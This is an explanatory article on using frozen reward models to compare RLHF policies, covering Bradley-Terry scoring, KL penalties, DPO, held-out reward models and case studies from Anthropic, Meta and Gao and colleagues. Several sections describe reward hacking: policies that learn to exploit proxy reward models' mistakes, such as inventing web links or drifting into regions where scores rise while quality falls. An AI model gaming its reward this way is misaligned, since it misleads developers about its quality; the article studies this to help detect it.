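# Fixed reward models as a common measure for comparing policies

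## Background: explicit rewards, implicit rewards and the score of a policy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Developers build reward models mainly to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one of several steps in the later training of a current model, along with imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

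A trained reward model can also be used to compare language models. It can score a response from any source, including language models that weren't used to build it, so a researcher can freeze its weights, give several models the same prompts and compare their average scores without asking people again after every training run. Some training methods, however, never produce a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of these direct alignment methods, trains the language model directly on preference comparisons. The only reward it produces is an implicit one, which a researcher can calculate from the trained model's probabilities, and each trained model has its own. How far an implicit reward can replace a separate, explicit reward model depends on a few pieces of algebra.

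In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained or compared is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A checkpoint is a copy of a policy saved at one point in its training.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for such scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are noisy too. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so any model of such data has to allow for people sometimes picking the worse response.

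The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 5 more than 99%. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the higher-scored response, so each additional point of difference multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7.

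Training fits the scores to the choices people made. In the usual construction, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out step by step, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into a single number. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the network's score for the chosen response is one point higher than its score for the rejected one, and 1.31 when it is one point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

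The formula also assumes that the log-odds of people's preferences add up. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so Bradley-Terry requires them to choose A over C 77.8% of the time. Real groups may not satisfy this assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three raters, each with a consistent ranking of three responses. Two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. The fitted scores are then a compromise, which Munos and colleagues prove depends on which responses were compared. So two reward models fitted to the same people's preferences can disagree just because the developers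 sampled different responses.

### Scoring a policy

A reward model scores one response at a time. The score of a policy is its expected reward, over prompts x from some collection D and over the responses that the policy itself writes:

J(π) = E over x ∼ D, y ∼ π(· | x) of r(x, y)

In practice, a researcher draws prompts, has the policy answer each one, scores the answers with the reward model and averages the scores. Using the policy's own answers is important. A check that needs less computation would count how often the policy's probabilities favour the better response in stored pairs, but the policy might never write either response. Zhang and Ranganath object to such accuracy measures for this reason, and cite earlier evidence that these measures correlate weakly with how often people prefer the policy's output.

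The win rate, the main alternative to mean reward, is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) formally defines it as the probability that the first policy's response wins, averaged over prompts and over one response from each policy. Direct comparisons are enough to estimate that average, without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

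Mean reward and win rate can rank two policies differently. Suppose a new policy's reward is 0.2 higher than the old policy's on nine prompts and 5 lower on a tenth. A judge who always picks the response with the higher reward gives the new policy a 90% win rate, but its mean reward has changed by (9 × 0.2 − 5)/10 = −0.32. Whether the new policy is better depends on whether nine small improvements make up for one large loss, which can't be determined from either statistic.

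The win rate also depends on the judge. A judge who chooses with Bradley-Terry noise prefers a response with a lead of 0.2 only 55% of the time, so the new policy's win rate on the same ten prompts falls from 90% to about 49.6%. Most of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from using a judge who counts a very small lead as a full win.

Mean reward and win rate can disagree even when the judge is noisy. Munos and colleagues construct a case in which Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Three possible responses have rewards of 0, log 2 (about 0.69) and log 9 (about 2.20). A steady policy always writes the middle one, for a mean of 0.69. An erratic policy writes the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one-third of the time, for a mean of 0.73. The erratic policy has the higher mean reward, but the steady policy wins 50 comparisons in 99. Mean reward averages log-odds, which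 grow in proportion to a response's lead in reward, while win rate averages probabilities, which level off near 100%. Once a response is four points ahead, a fifth point barely changes its chance of winning.

Zhang and Ranganath favor win rate. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability that the judge prefers the response, and to weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both requirements are win rate and variants of it that first apply an increasing function to the probabilities. If Bradley-Terry describes the judge, mean reward equals, up to a constant, the variant that uses log-odds as the increasing function. The circle of three raters shows that this condition doesn't always hold.

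Mean reward gives each policy a single number, so a researcher can use it to order forty checkpoints, allowing for ties. Head-to-head results don't always give an order. In another example from Munos and colleagues, with the numbers treated as rewards, one policy draws at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. If the larger number always wins, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. All three have a mean reward of 5, so they tie on that measure.

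### Reward and distance from the starting policy

A policy that chases reward with nothing to hold it back can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ∼ π(· | x) of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

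We can estimate the divergence, in nats, by sampling many responses from the trained policy and averaging the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and training moves the split to 88/12, the divergence is about 0.33 nats.

The training objective subtracts this distance from the reward, averaged over prompts:

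maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per nat. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the policy's output and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid. In their experiments on writing style, where raters judged style alone, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

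Because of this trade-off, a policy's reward means little without its KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence is not necessarily an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences when their random seeds differed, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to steer each run towards a chosen divergence.

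The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β), divided by the total Z(x) that makes the probabilities add to one. To derive this, Rafailov and colleagues divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. They then move the reward term inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). Dividing that product by Z(x) turns it into a proper distribution, π_r, and correcting for the division outside the logarithm gives KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimized, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r.

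For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and β = 0.5. The reward of 1 multiplies the better response's weight by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%.

### The reward inside a policy

DPO rests on reading the solution backwards. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward appears in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

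r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. But the term depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues can then replace r in the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward network or reinforcement learning.

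The expression β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. Any policy has one, however it was produced, and would be optimal for that reward given the reference policy and β. In the two-response example, the explicit rewards were 1 and 0, and the implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72. Both are lower by β log Z(x), which is 0.72, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

The implicit reward omits the offset β log Z(x), which does not affect how it ranks responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given reference policy and β, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward in exactly one way, after a shift for each prompt. But the offset matters when comparing policies because it depends on the reward, so the implicit rewards of two policies that are optimal for different rewards generally omit different offsets. A worse problem is that the implicit reward,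 averaged over a policy's own responses, equals β times the KL divergence, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states this identity for each prompt.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Explicit reward models also have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Raters compare two answers to the same question, never an answer about tax law with an answer about cake, so their choices contain no information about whether 3 points for the tax answer is better than 2 points for the cake answer.

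The shift doesn't affect comparisons that use a single reward model and a single set of prompts, because it adds the same amount to every policy's mean and cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. It no longer cancels if the policies answered different prompts or if different reward models scored them, so researchers then need a common reference point. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared many reward models and recentred each so that the initial policy scored 0 on average.

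The scale of a reward model is less arbitrary than its zero point, because under Bradley-Terry the noise in people's choices fixes it. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the gap between their rewards has to be one point. If the labels always favour the better response, nothing fixes the scale, and the network can keep lowering its loss by widening every gap. Gao and colleagues used labels of this kind and had to rescale their reward models afterwards.

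Rescaling the rewards affects training even though it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) notes that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still train different policies. Doubling the rewards in the two-response example, from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, raises the probability of the better response from 88% to 98%. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that dividing rewards by their standard deviation also amounts to rescaling the coefficient on the KL term.

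When scores are used to compare policies, multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the policies' order, but changing some score differences more than others can reverse it. In the ten-prompt example, if the one large loss were 1 point instead of 5, every prompt would keep its winner, but the mean change would go from −0.32 to +0.08. A reward model can therefore score the better response higher in every pair and still put two policies in the wrong order if it gets the size of the differences wrong.

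### When a reward model can serve as a common measure

The first requirement is that the reward model's weights stay frozen. Researchers can easily violate it by accident, because some training procedures update the reward model as they go. Ziegler and colleagues, in the version of their method that collected fresh comparisons during training, retrained the reward model 19 times after the policy had started learning. Early and late scores from such a run come from different versions of the reward model, so a rise between them could come from a change in the policy or in the reward model. Freezing one version and rescoring all the checkpoints with it solves this problem.

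The same frozen model must also score every policy in the comparison, on the same prompts, or the offsets no longer cancel. None of the policies should have trained on it. A policy that trains on a reward model learns, among other things, which of the model's mistakes raise its score, so its score overstates its quality by more than the score of a policy that didn't train on that model. With enough of this training, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Ziegler and colleagues saw a version of this problem with human judges. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose choices had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

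A reward model that meets all these conditions is fair to the policies only in that none of them could have learned to exploit it. It may still be biased towards long answers and so favour policies that write them.

Reward models are named for their role in an experiment. A policy is trained to maximize the score from the proxy reward model. That score shows whether the optimization worked, but is poor evidence of anything else. A held-out reward model is trained on preference data that neither the policy nor the proxy saw, and researchers use it to check whether gains on the proxy carry over. The check is less independent when the same raters supplied the data for both reward models, because both will learn those raters' habits even if the researchers split the data carefully.

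A gold reward model replaces human judgement. It supplies the labels used to train the proxies, and its score is treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues used one because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They could therefore measure exactly how far a proxy differs from the gold model, but not how far either differs from human judgement. A reward model becomes gold through how it is used. Gao and colleagues took theirs from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that had used reward models as the training signal, which is the role of a proxy.

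## Comparing checkpoints and training runs at Anthropic and Meta

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a team usually tries several recipes. Developers use reward models to narrow the choice and keep human judgement for the most important comparisons. Anthropic published a description of this practice in 2022, and Meta did so in 2023. Both companies also checked the scores against a judge other than the reward model used to train the policy. In 2026 Meta published a similar account of a commercial chat product, including one release that had an unusually high reward-model score but disappointing results among users.

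### Anthropic's split of the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Most of the experiments used a dataset of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and about 44,000 comparisons in which the workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two.

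To find out how far the policies were exploiting their proxies, the researchers borrowed the idea of a test set from supervised learning. They split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models, which they call preference models, on each half. They then trained policies against a "train" preference model, the proxy, and scored them at intervals during training with a "test" preference model, the held-out reward model.

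They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. In one series of runs, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter proxy, and in another, each trained against a proxy of its own size. Seven held-out reward models, one of each size, then scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per series. Comparing the two series helps separate the effects of a small policy from those of a small reward model.

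In every case the proxy and held-out scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. In the main example they agreed for about 150,000 training samples. The gap after that point means the proxy overstated the gains, but the policy may still have been improving, because the held-out score can keep rising more slowly than the proxy score. A developer with both curves would do better to choose the checkpoint with the highest held-out score than to stop where the curves separate.

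Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small proxies eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model. Larger held-out models also separated strong and weak policies more widely, which Bai and colleagues take as further evidence of robustness. Their reading is reasonable if the models are calibrated, because the scale of scores in a calibrated Bradley-Terry model is tied to how accurately it predicts people's choices. Without calibration, the wider gap could simply reflect a wider scale.

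The figure of 150,000 samples comes from experiments in which the policies wrote at most 32 tokens per response and the KL coefficient was only 0.001. Since the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward, so it barely limited how far the policies could optimize the proxy. A stronger penalty or longer responses could change the number of samples at which the scores diverge.

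Bai and colleagues also found that, early in training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. This relationship helps when comparing runs of different lengths. When the same reward models trained and scored policies of different sizes, the curves were roughly parallel. The researchers suggest that a developer could use a small policy's run and a large policy's starting score to predict how the large policy would do after training.

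"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls the split experiments inconclusive because the train and test models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". This could happen for several reasons. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, and at one stage about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Both reward models had also been trained earlier on the same kinds of data, first general text and then comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. And the crowdworkers, who weren't expected to check facts thoroughly, often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If both halves of the data reflect that preference, a policy that learns to invent links can raise its score on both reward models.

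### What the crowdworkers added

Bai and colleagues regarded direct human comparison of checkpoints as the more rigorous test, and used it on the policies from the last stage of the project. By then they had spent about five weeks on what they call online training, in which they used their latest policies to collect new comparisons roughly every week, then trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. Crowdworkers talked with two checkpoints at a time and chose a response at each turn. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo scores, which are best known from chess.

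Elo scores use the same formula as Bradley-Terry on a different scale. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the researchers could convert the reward model's scores into predicted Elo scores and compare them with the crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers found large improvements during training, but the predictions were considerably too high.

The reward model's predictions differed from the crowdworkers' results partly because they were based on different conversations. For the predictions, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the checkpoints under comparison wrote all the assistant's turns. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. They would have overestimated the reward model's faults if they had only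 compared the original predictions with the crowdworkers' results.

Another possible cause is that people's preferences may not add up as Bradley-Terry assumes, in which case a large lead made up of several smaller ones would be overstated. Finally, the reward model may have overrated responses from a policy trained to maximize its scores. The researchers also tested whether the sizes of the score differences were to blame. They recalculated the Elo scores using only which response in each pair the reward model scored higher, and this made little difference.

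This test scored the policy with the same reward model used to train it. The result is therefore evidence of how much a reward model overestimates a policy trained against it, but it doesn't show how closely a held-out model would have tracked the crowdworkers' judgments.

Bai and colleagues also used human comparison to test whether online training worked better because of the kind of data it collected or just because it collected more. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial dataset, and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages of data collection. Human comparison was the fairest test because each policy had its own proxy, and using either proxy as the judge would have favoured one side. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

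The crowdworkers who compared the checkpoints still came from the group whose preferences had trained the models. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If they liked broken links when supplying the training data, they would probably like them when comparing checkpoints too, and the links would raise a checkpoint's Elo score.

### Choosing among versions of Llama 2

Meta faced the same problem over a longer series of policies. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each round produced several candidates with different training choices. To save money and time, the researchers picked the best candidates by their improvement in reward under the latest reward models. Human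 raters later checked the major versions.

A reward model's scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt, so the researchers also checked whether individual scores were meaningful. They collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety and had three annotators rate each answer from 1 to 7. Average reward rose with the human rating, and they concluded that the reward could serve as a measure of single responses.

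The test is good evidence that the offsets were not very different, since large random offsets would have hidden the relationship. But it concerns averages at each rating level. Touvron and colleagues also use "calibrated" in a weaker sense than Bai and colleagues, who checked whether a given difference in score predicted how often people chose the better response. A reward model can pass the Llama 2 test and still give an inaccurate estimate of the size of the difference between two policies.

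Choosing between similar candidates is also harder than choosing between good and bad answers. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs when they considered one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. As the policies improved, more pairs fell into the latter group. Averaging over many prompts can still reveal a small difference if the reward model's mistakes are random. If the mistakes consistently favour one style of answer, adding more prompts won't remove the error.

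Touvron and colleagues knew that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), so they also scored the policies with a more general reward model, trained on various open-source preference datasets, and checked whether the two measures diverged. They saw no divergence and suggested that their regular updates to the reward model might be preventing it. The check was not fully independent, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on open-source preference data.

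Meta's researchers also used GPT-4 to judge comparisons with ChatGPT, since their own reward models might favour their own policies. They used 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, and randomly swapped the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness from RLHF-V3 onwards when Meta's reward models scored the answers. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. A language-model judge has its own biases, but GPT-4 had not supplied the reward for training these policies.

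Human raters judged the two models to be closer than GPT-4 did. On a separate set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, or won about 53% with ties excluded. The difference from GPT-4's figure may come from the prompts as well as the judges. The set-up also affected the result, since Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44% when the researchers removed the general instructions they had given ChatGPT.

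The average score can also rise while a policy gets worse at one kind of task. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the researchers noticed by reading its output. They had trained it only on responses from the previous version, and they fixed the problem by bringing back the best responses from all earlier versions. To guard against regressions, they also collected responses from both the old and new policies for the next round of annotation, so the training data included human comparisons of the two at no extra cost.

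### Why the latest reward model is a changing measure

Meta kept updating its reward models because the policy, as it improved, produced kinds of responses that older reward models had not been trained on, which could quickly reduce their accuracy. But this meant that scores from different rounds came from different networks, as they did when Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model.

Suppose that reward model 3 gives policy 3 a mean score of 1.8, and that reward model 4 gives policy 4 a mean score of 1.5. The new policy seems to be worse by 0.3. When the developers score policy 3 again with reward model 4, however, it gets only 1.1. The apparent change has two parts:

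1.5 − 1.8 = (1.5 − 1.1) + (1.1 − 1.8) = 0.4 − 0.7

The policy improved by 0.4 as measured by reward model 4. The other −0.7 of the change is the difference between the two reward models' scores for the same old policy. Rescoring all the checkpoints with one frozen reward model removes this difference. Rescoring takes little compute if the developers have saved the responses, because they only need to run the reward model over them.

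If rescoring isn't possible, researchers can anchor the scores to a common reference policy. Suppose the starting policy scores 0.9 with reward model 3 and 0.2 with reward model 4. Policy 3 is then 0.9 above the reference and policy 4 is 1.3 above it, which recovers the improvement of 0.4. Bai and colleagues similarly put reward models of different sizes on one graph by subtracting each model's mean score on a held-out dataset of several thousand samples. They apologised that unrelated graphs in the paper might use different datasets for this, which would give those graphs different zero points.

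Anchoring removes a constant difference between reward models but does not correct for differences in scale. If reward model 4 doubled every difference in score, policy 3's lead over the reference would grow from 0.9 to 1.8 without any change in the policy. Ordinary improvements to the training method can cause such changes in scale. Touvron and colleagues added a margin to the reward-model loss to teach the model larger differences for pairs with a clear winner, and found that the margin pushed scores towards the extremes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores on the reference responses can correct for a uniform change of scale, but not for disagreement between reward models about which responses are better.

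The prompts have to stay the same too. Meta asked its annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and reward scores fell over time across the batches. Touvron and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder prompts. Someone who scored each policy only on the newest prompts could easily have mistaken the lower scores for a decline in quality.

That leaves the question of which reward model to freeze. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons available by then, and tested them on data from different dates. Annotators judged responses in existing conversations for the static data and held their own conversations with the characters for the interactive data. Random guessing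 would give 50% accuracy.

| Latest training data | Static, September | Static, December | Interactive, September | Interactive, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 66.9% |

The December reward model was at least as accurate on the September data as the September model, but the September model was barely better than guessing on the interactive data from December. These results favour rescoring old policies with the newest reward model over keeping the first one as a permanent standard.

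Developers often train the newest policy against the newest reward model, which then overstates that policy's progress. A developer could avoid this by combining Anthropic's method with rescoring. It would set aside some comparisons in every round, train a separate reward model on all the data set aside so far, and use that model only for evaluation. The proxies would then have less data to learn from.

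### A high score and a failed release

For Meta's character project, which is used in a live product, Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1, and ran the same evaluation on intermediate checkpoints and finished candidates. The evaluation included standard benchmarks, human comparisons before the public launch, measures of habits such as needless refusals, and reward-model win rates against the previous version on the same prompts. After the launch, they tested new versions for a week on randomly chosen users, while a control group used the existing model.

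The project used two kinds of Bradley-Terry reward model. A pointwise model scored each response separately, and a pairwise model compared both responses and predicted the winner. Only the pointwise scores were used in reinforcement learning, but both models were used in the evaluation. The pairwise model may therefore detect exploits that depend on scoring responses separately. It is less likely to detect errors in the labels, because both models started from the same language model and were trained on the same preference data.

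Nie and colleagues also report that their reward models' average scores were a poor guide to a prompt's difficulty, because the scores often reflected features such as conversation length. This is the problem of prompt offsets again, and a reason to be careful about extending Llama 2's calibration result to other reward models. Win rates on matched prompts avoid this problem.

Before the launch, people preferred each new version over the one before it between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The reward-model win rates were higher, from 53.6% to 57.6%. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect reward model, because people's choices are noisier. By both measures, every new version was an improvement.

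After the launch, version 12 had a high reward-model win rate on user traffic but did poorly in the test with users. The win rate rose to 70.7%, while successful versions had usually stayed between 50% and 65%, so a team that looked only at this figure would have considered version 12 a great success. On internal traffic, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the test with users, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, rose by just 0.05%, and engagement depth, which measures how much the active users did, fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%, respectively.

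Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. Later versions stayed within this limit and again produced gains. The explanation is plausible, but the exact limit is based on eight releases and one clear failure. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most other versions. The researchers corrected this separately by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data, so the lower win rates may not fully explain the recovery. Engagement is also only one measure of quality, and people may spend longer with a chatbot for reasons other than getting better answers.

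### Other ways to choose a checkpoint

Many recent projects choose checkpoints by scoring them on new prompts with the same reward they used for training. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, builds a fixed set of questions outside the training data and selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy according to the training judge. All checkpoints answer the same questions, so the comparison is consistent. Testing on new questions can detect a policy that has merely learned the training questions, but not one that has learned to exploit the judge.

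The average score isn't always the right one to maximize, either. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) studies policies that write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Its selection rule draws 32 responses to each of 128 fixed prompts and averages the top 10 scores for each prompt, so a policy with a modest average but some excellent responses can win. The paper applies the same rule to every training method it compares, so no method gets a rule that suits it better. However, the final results are also reward-model scores, so they don't provide an independent check.

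*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ranking checkpoints with rewards already collected during training. Each checkpoint's score is the average reward on the hardest few percent of samples from the preceding training steps. This avoids a separate evaluation and gives more attention to hard cases, but each checkpoint is scored on different samples instead of a fixed set of prompts, and the answers come from slightly earlier versions of the policy.

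According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere tried four preference-training methods (SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO) for one of its models. It chose a final checkpoint trained with SRPO because that method did best across its evaluation tasks, and did not rely on a single reward score. Cohere had an internal reward model, but had trained it on the same preference pairs as the policy, so it would not have been a properly held-out measure. The company also used reward models trained on its most recent checkpoints to produce new training data, so scores from different rounds would have had the same comparability problem as Meta's.

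### When two reward models share an error

Holding out data protects against errors that belong to one reward model alone. A small calculation shows how much it can miss when both models share an error. Let q be a response's true quality, c an error common to both reward models, and u and v their private errors:

proxy score = q + c + u

held-out score = q + c + v

Suppose all four quantities are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error. The proxy score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When we select responses for a high proxy score, each component contributes to the gain in proportion to its share of this variance, so a proxy gain of 2 consists, on average, of 1 point of true quality, 0.5 points of shared error and 0.5 points of the proxy's private error.

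The held-out score rises by 1.5 because it includes the quality and the shared error but not the proxy's private error. The held-out model's own private error is unrelated to the selection and averages zero. A developer who compares the two scores sees that the proxy's gain is 0.5 points larger. But 1 point of the proxy's gain was false, so the comparison reveals only half of it.

Training more held-out models on the same kind of data wouldn't help, because their average would still rise by 1.5. The developer would only become more certain of the wrong figure. Close agreement between the reward models isn't necessarily reassuring either. If the shared error had a variance of 0.9 and each private error a variance of 0.1, the correlation between the two models would increase from 0.75 to 0.95. True quality would still rise by 1, but the held-out score would rise by 1.9 and reveal only a tenth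 of the loss.

Shared errors can also put policies in the wrong order. Suppose another policy, trained on examples written by experts, improves true quality by 1.2 without increasing either kind of error. The held-out model measures a gain of 1.2 for this policy and 1.5 for the first, so it ranks the first higher, even though the first improved true quality by only 1. Freezing the held-out model and using the same prompts for both policies does not correct this.

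A judge from a different source may share fewer errors with the proxy, which is the reason for using Meta's more general reward model or GPT-4 as a judge, and for asking raters to check things that the original labellers ignored, such as whether links work. But a developer can't calculate the size of the shared error from the two reward models' scores, because it affects both of them in the same way as true quality. In the example, the covariance between their scores is 1.5, but it would also be 1.5 if true quality had a variance of 1.5 and there were no shared error. To separate shared error from true quality, researchers need judgements from outside both models, or an experiment in which they decide in advance what counts as true quality.

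## An experiment with a gold reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to plot a full curve of how quality changes with continued optimization against a proxy. Human labels would have been expensive because such a curve takes many measurements and the differences between neighbouring points are small.

### Building the proxies

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Each policy had already learned to imitate answers that people wrote for InstructGPT, and the researchers measured KL divergence from that starting point.

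The researchers made the training data by having a policy generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, scoring both with the gold model, and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and used the rest to measure each proxy's loss on unseen pairs. They also tried two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because both did little better than guessing.

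Because the labels recorded only which response won, Gao and colleagues had to correct the proxies' scale afterwards. They multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted probabilities closest to the gold model's, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Proxy and gold gains can then be plotted on the same graph. The best-of-n results didn't depend on these corrections, because the corrections never change which response scores highest.

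### Optimizing with best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no weights, but the responses it keeps follow a new distribution, so it counts as a new policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 2, for example, the best possible response becomes twice as probable, a median response stays as probable as before, and the worst disappears. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n keeps gives

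KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. It is exact if no two responses tie. Language models sometimes write the same response twice, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as an upper bound.

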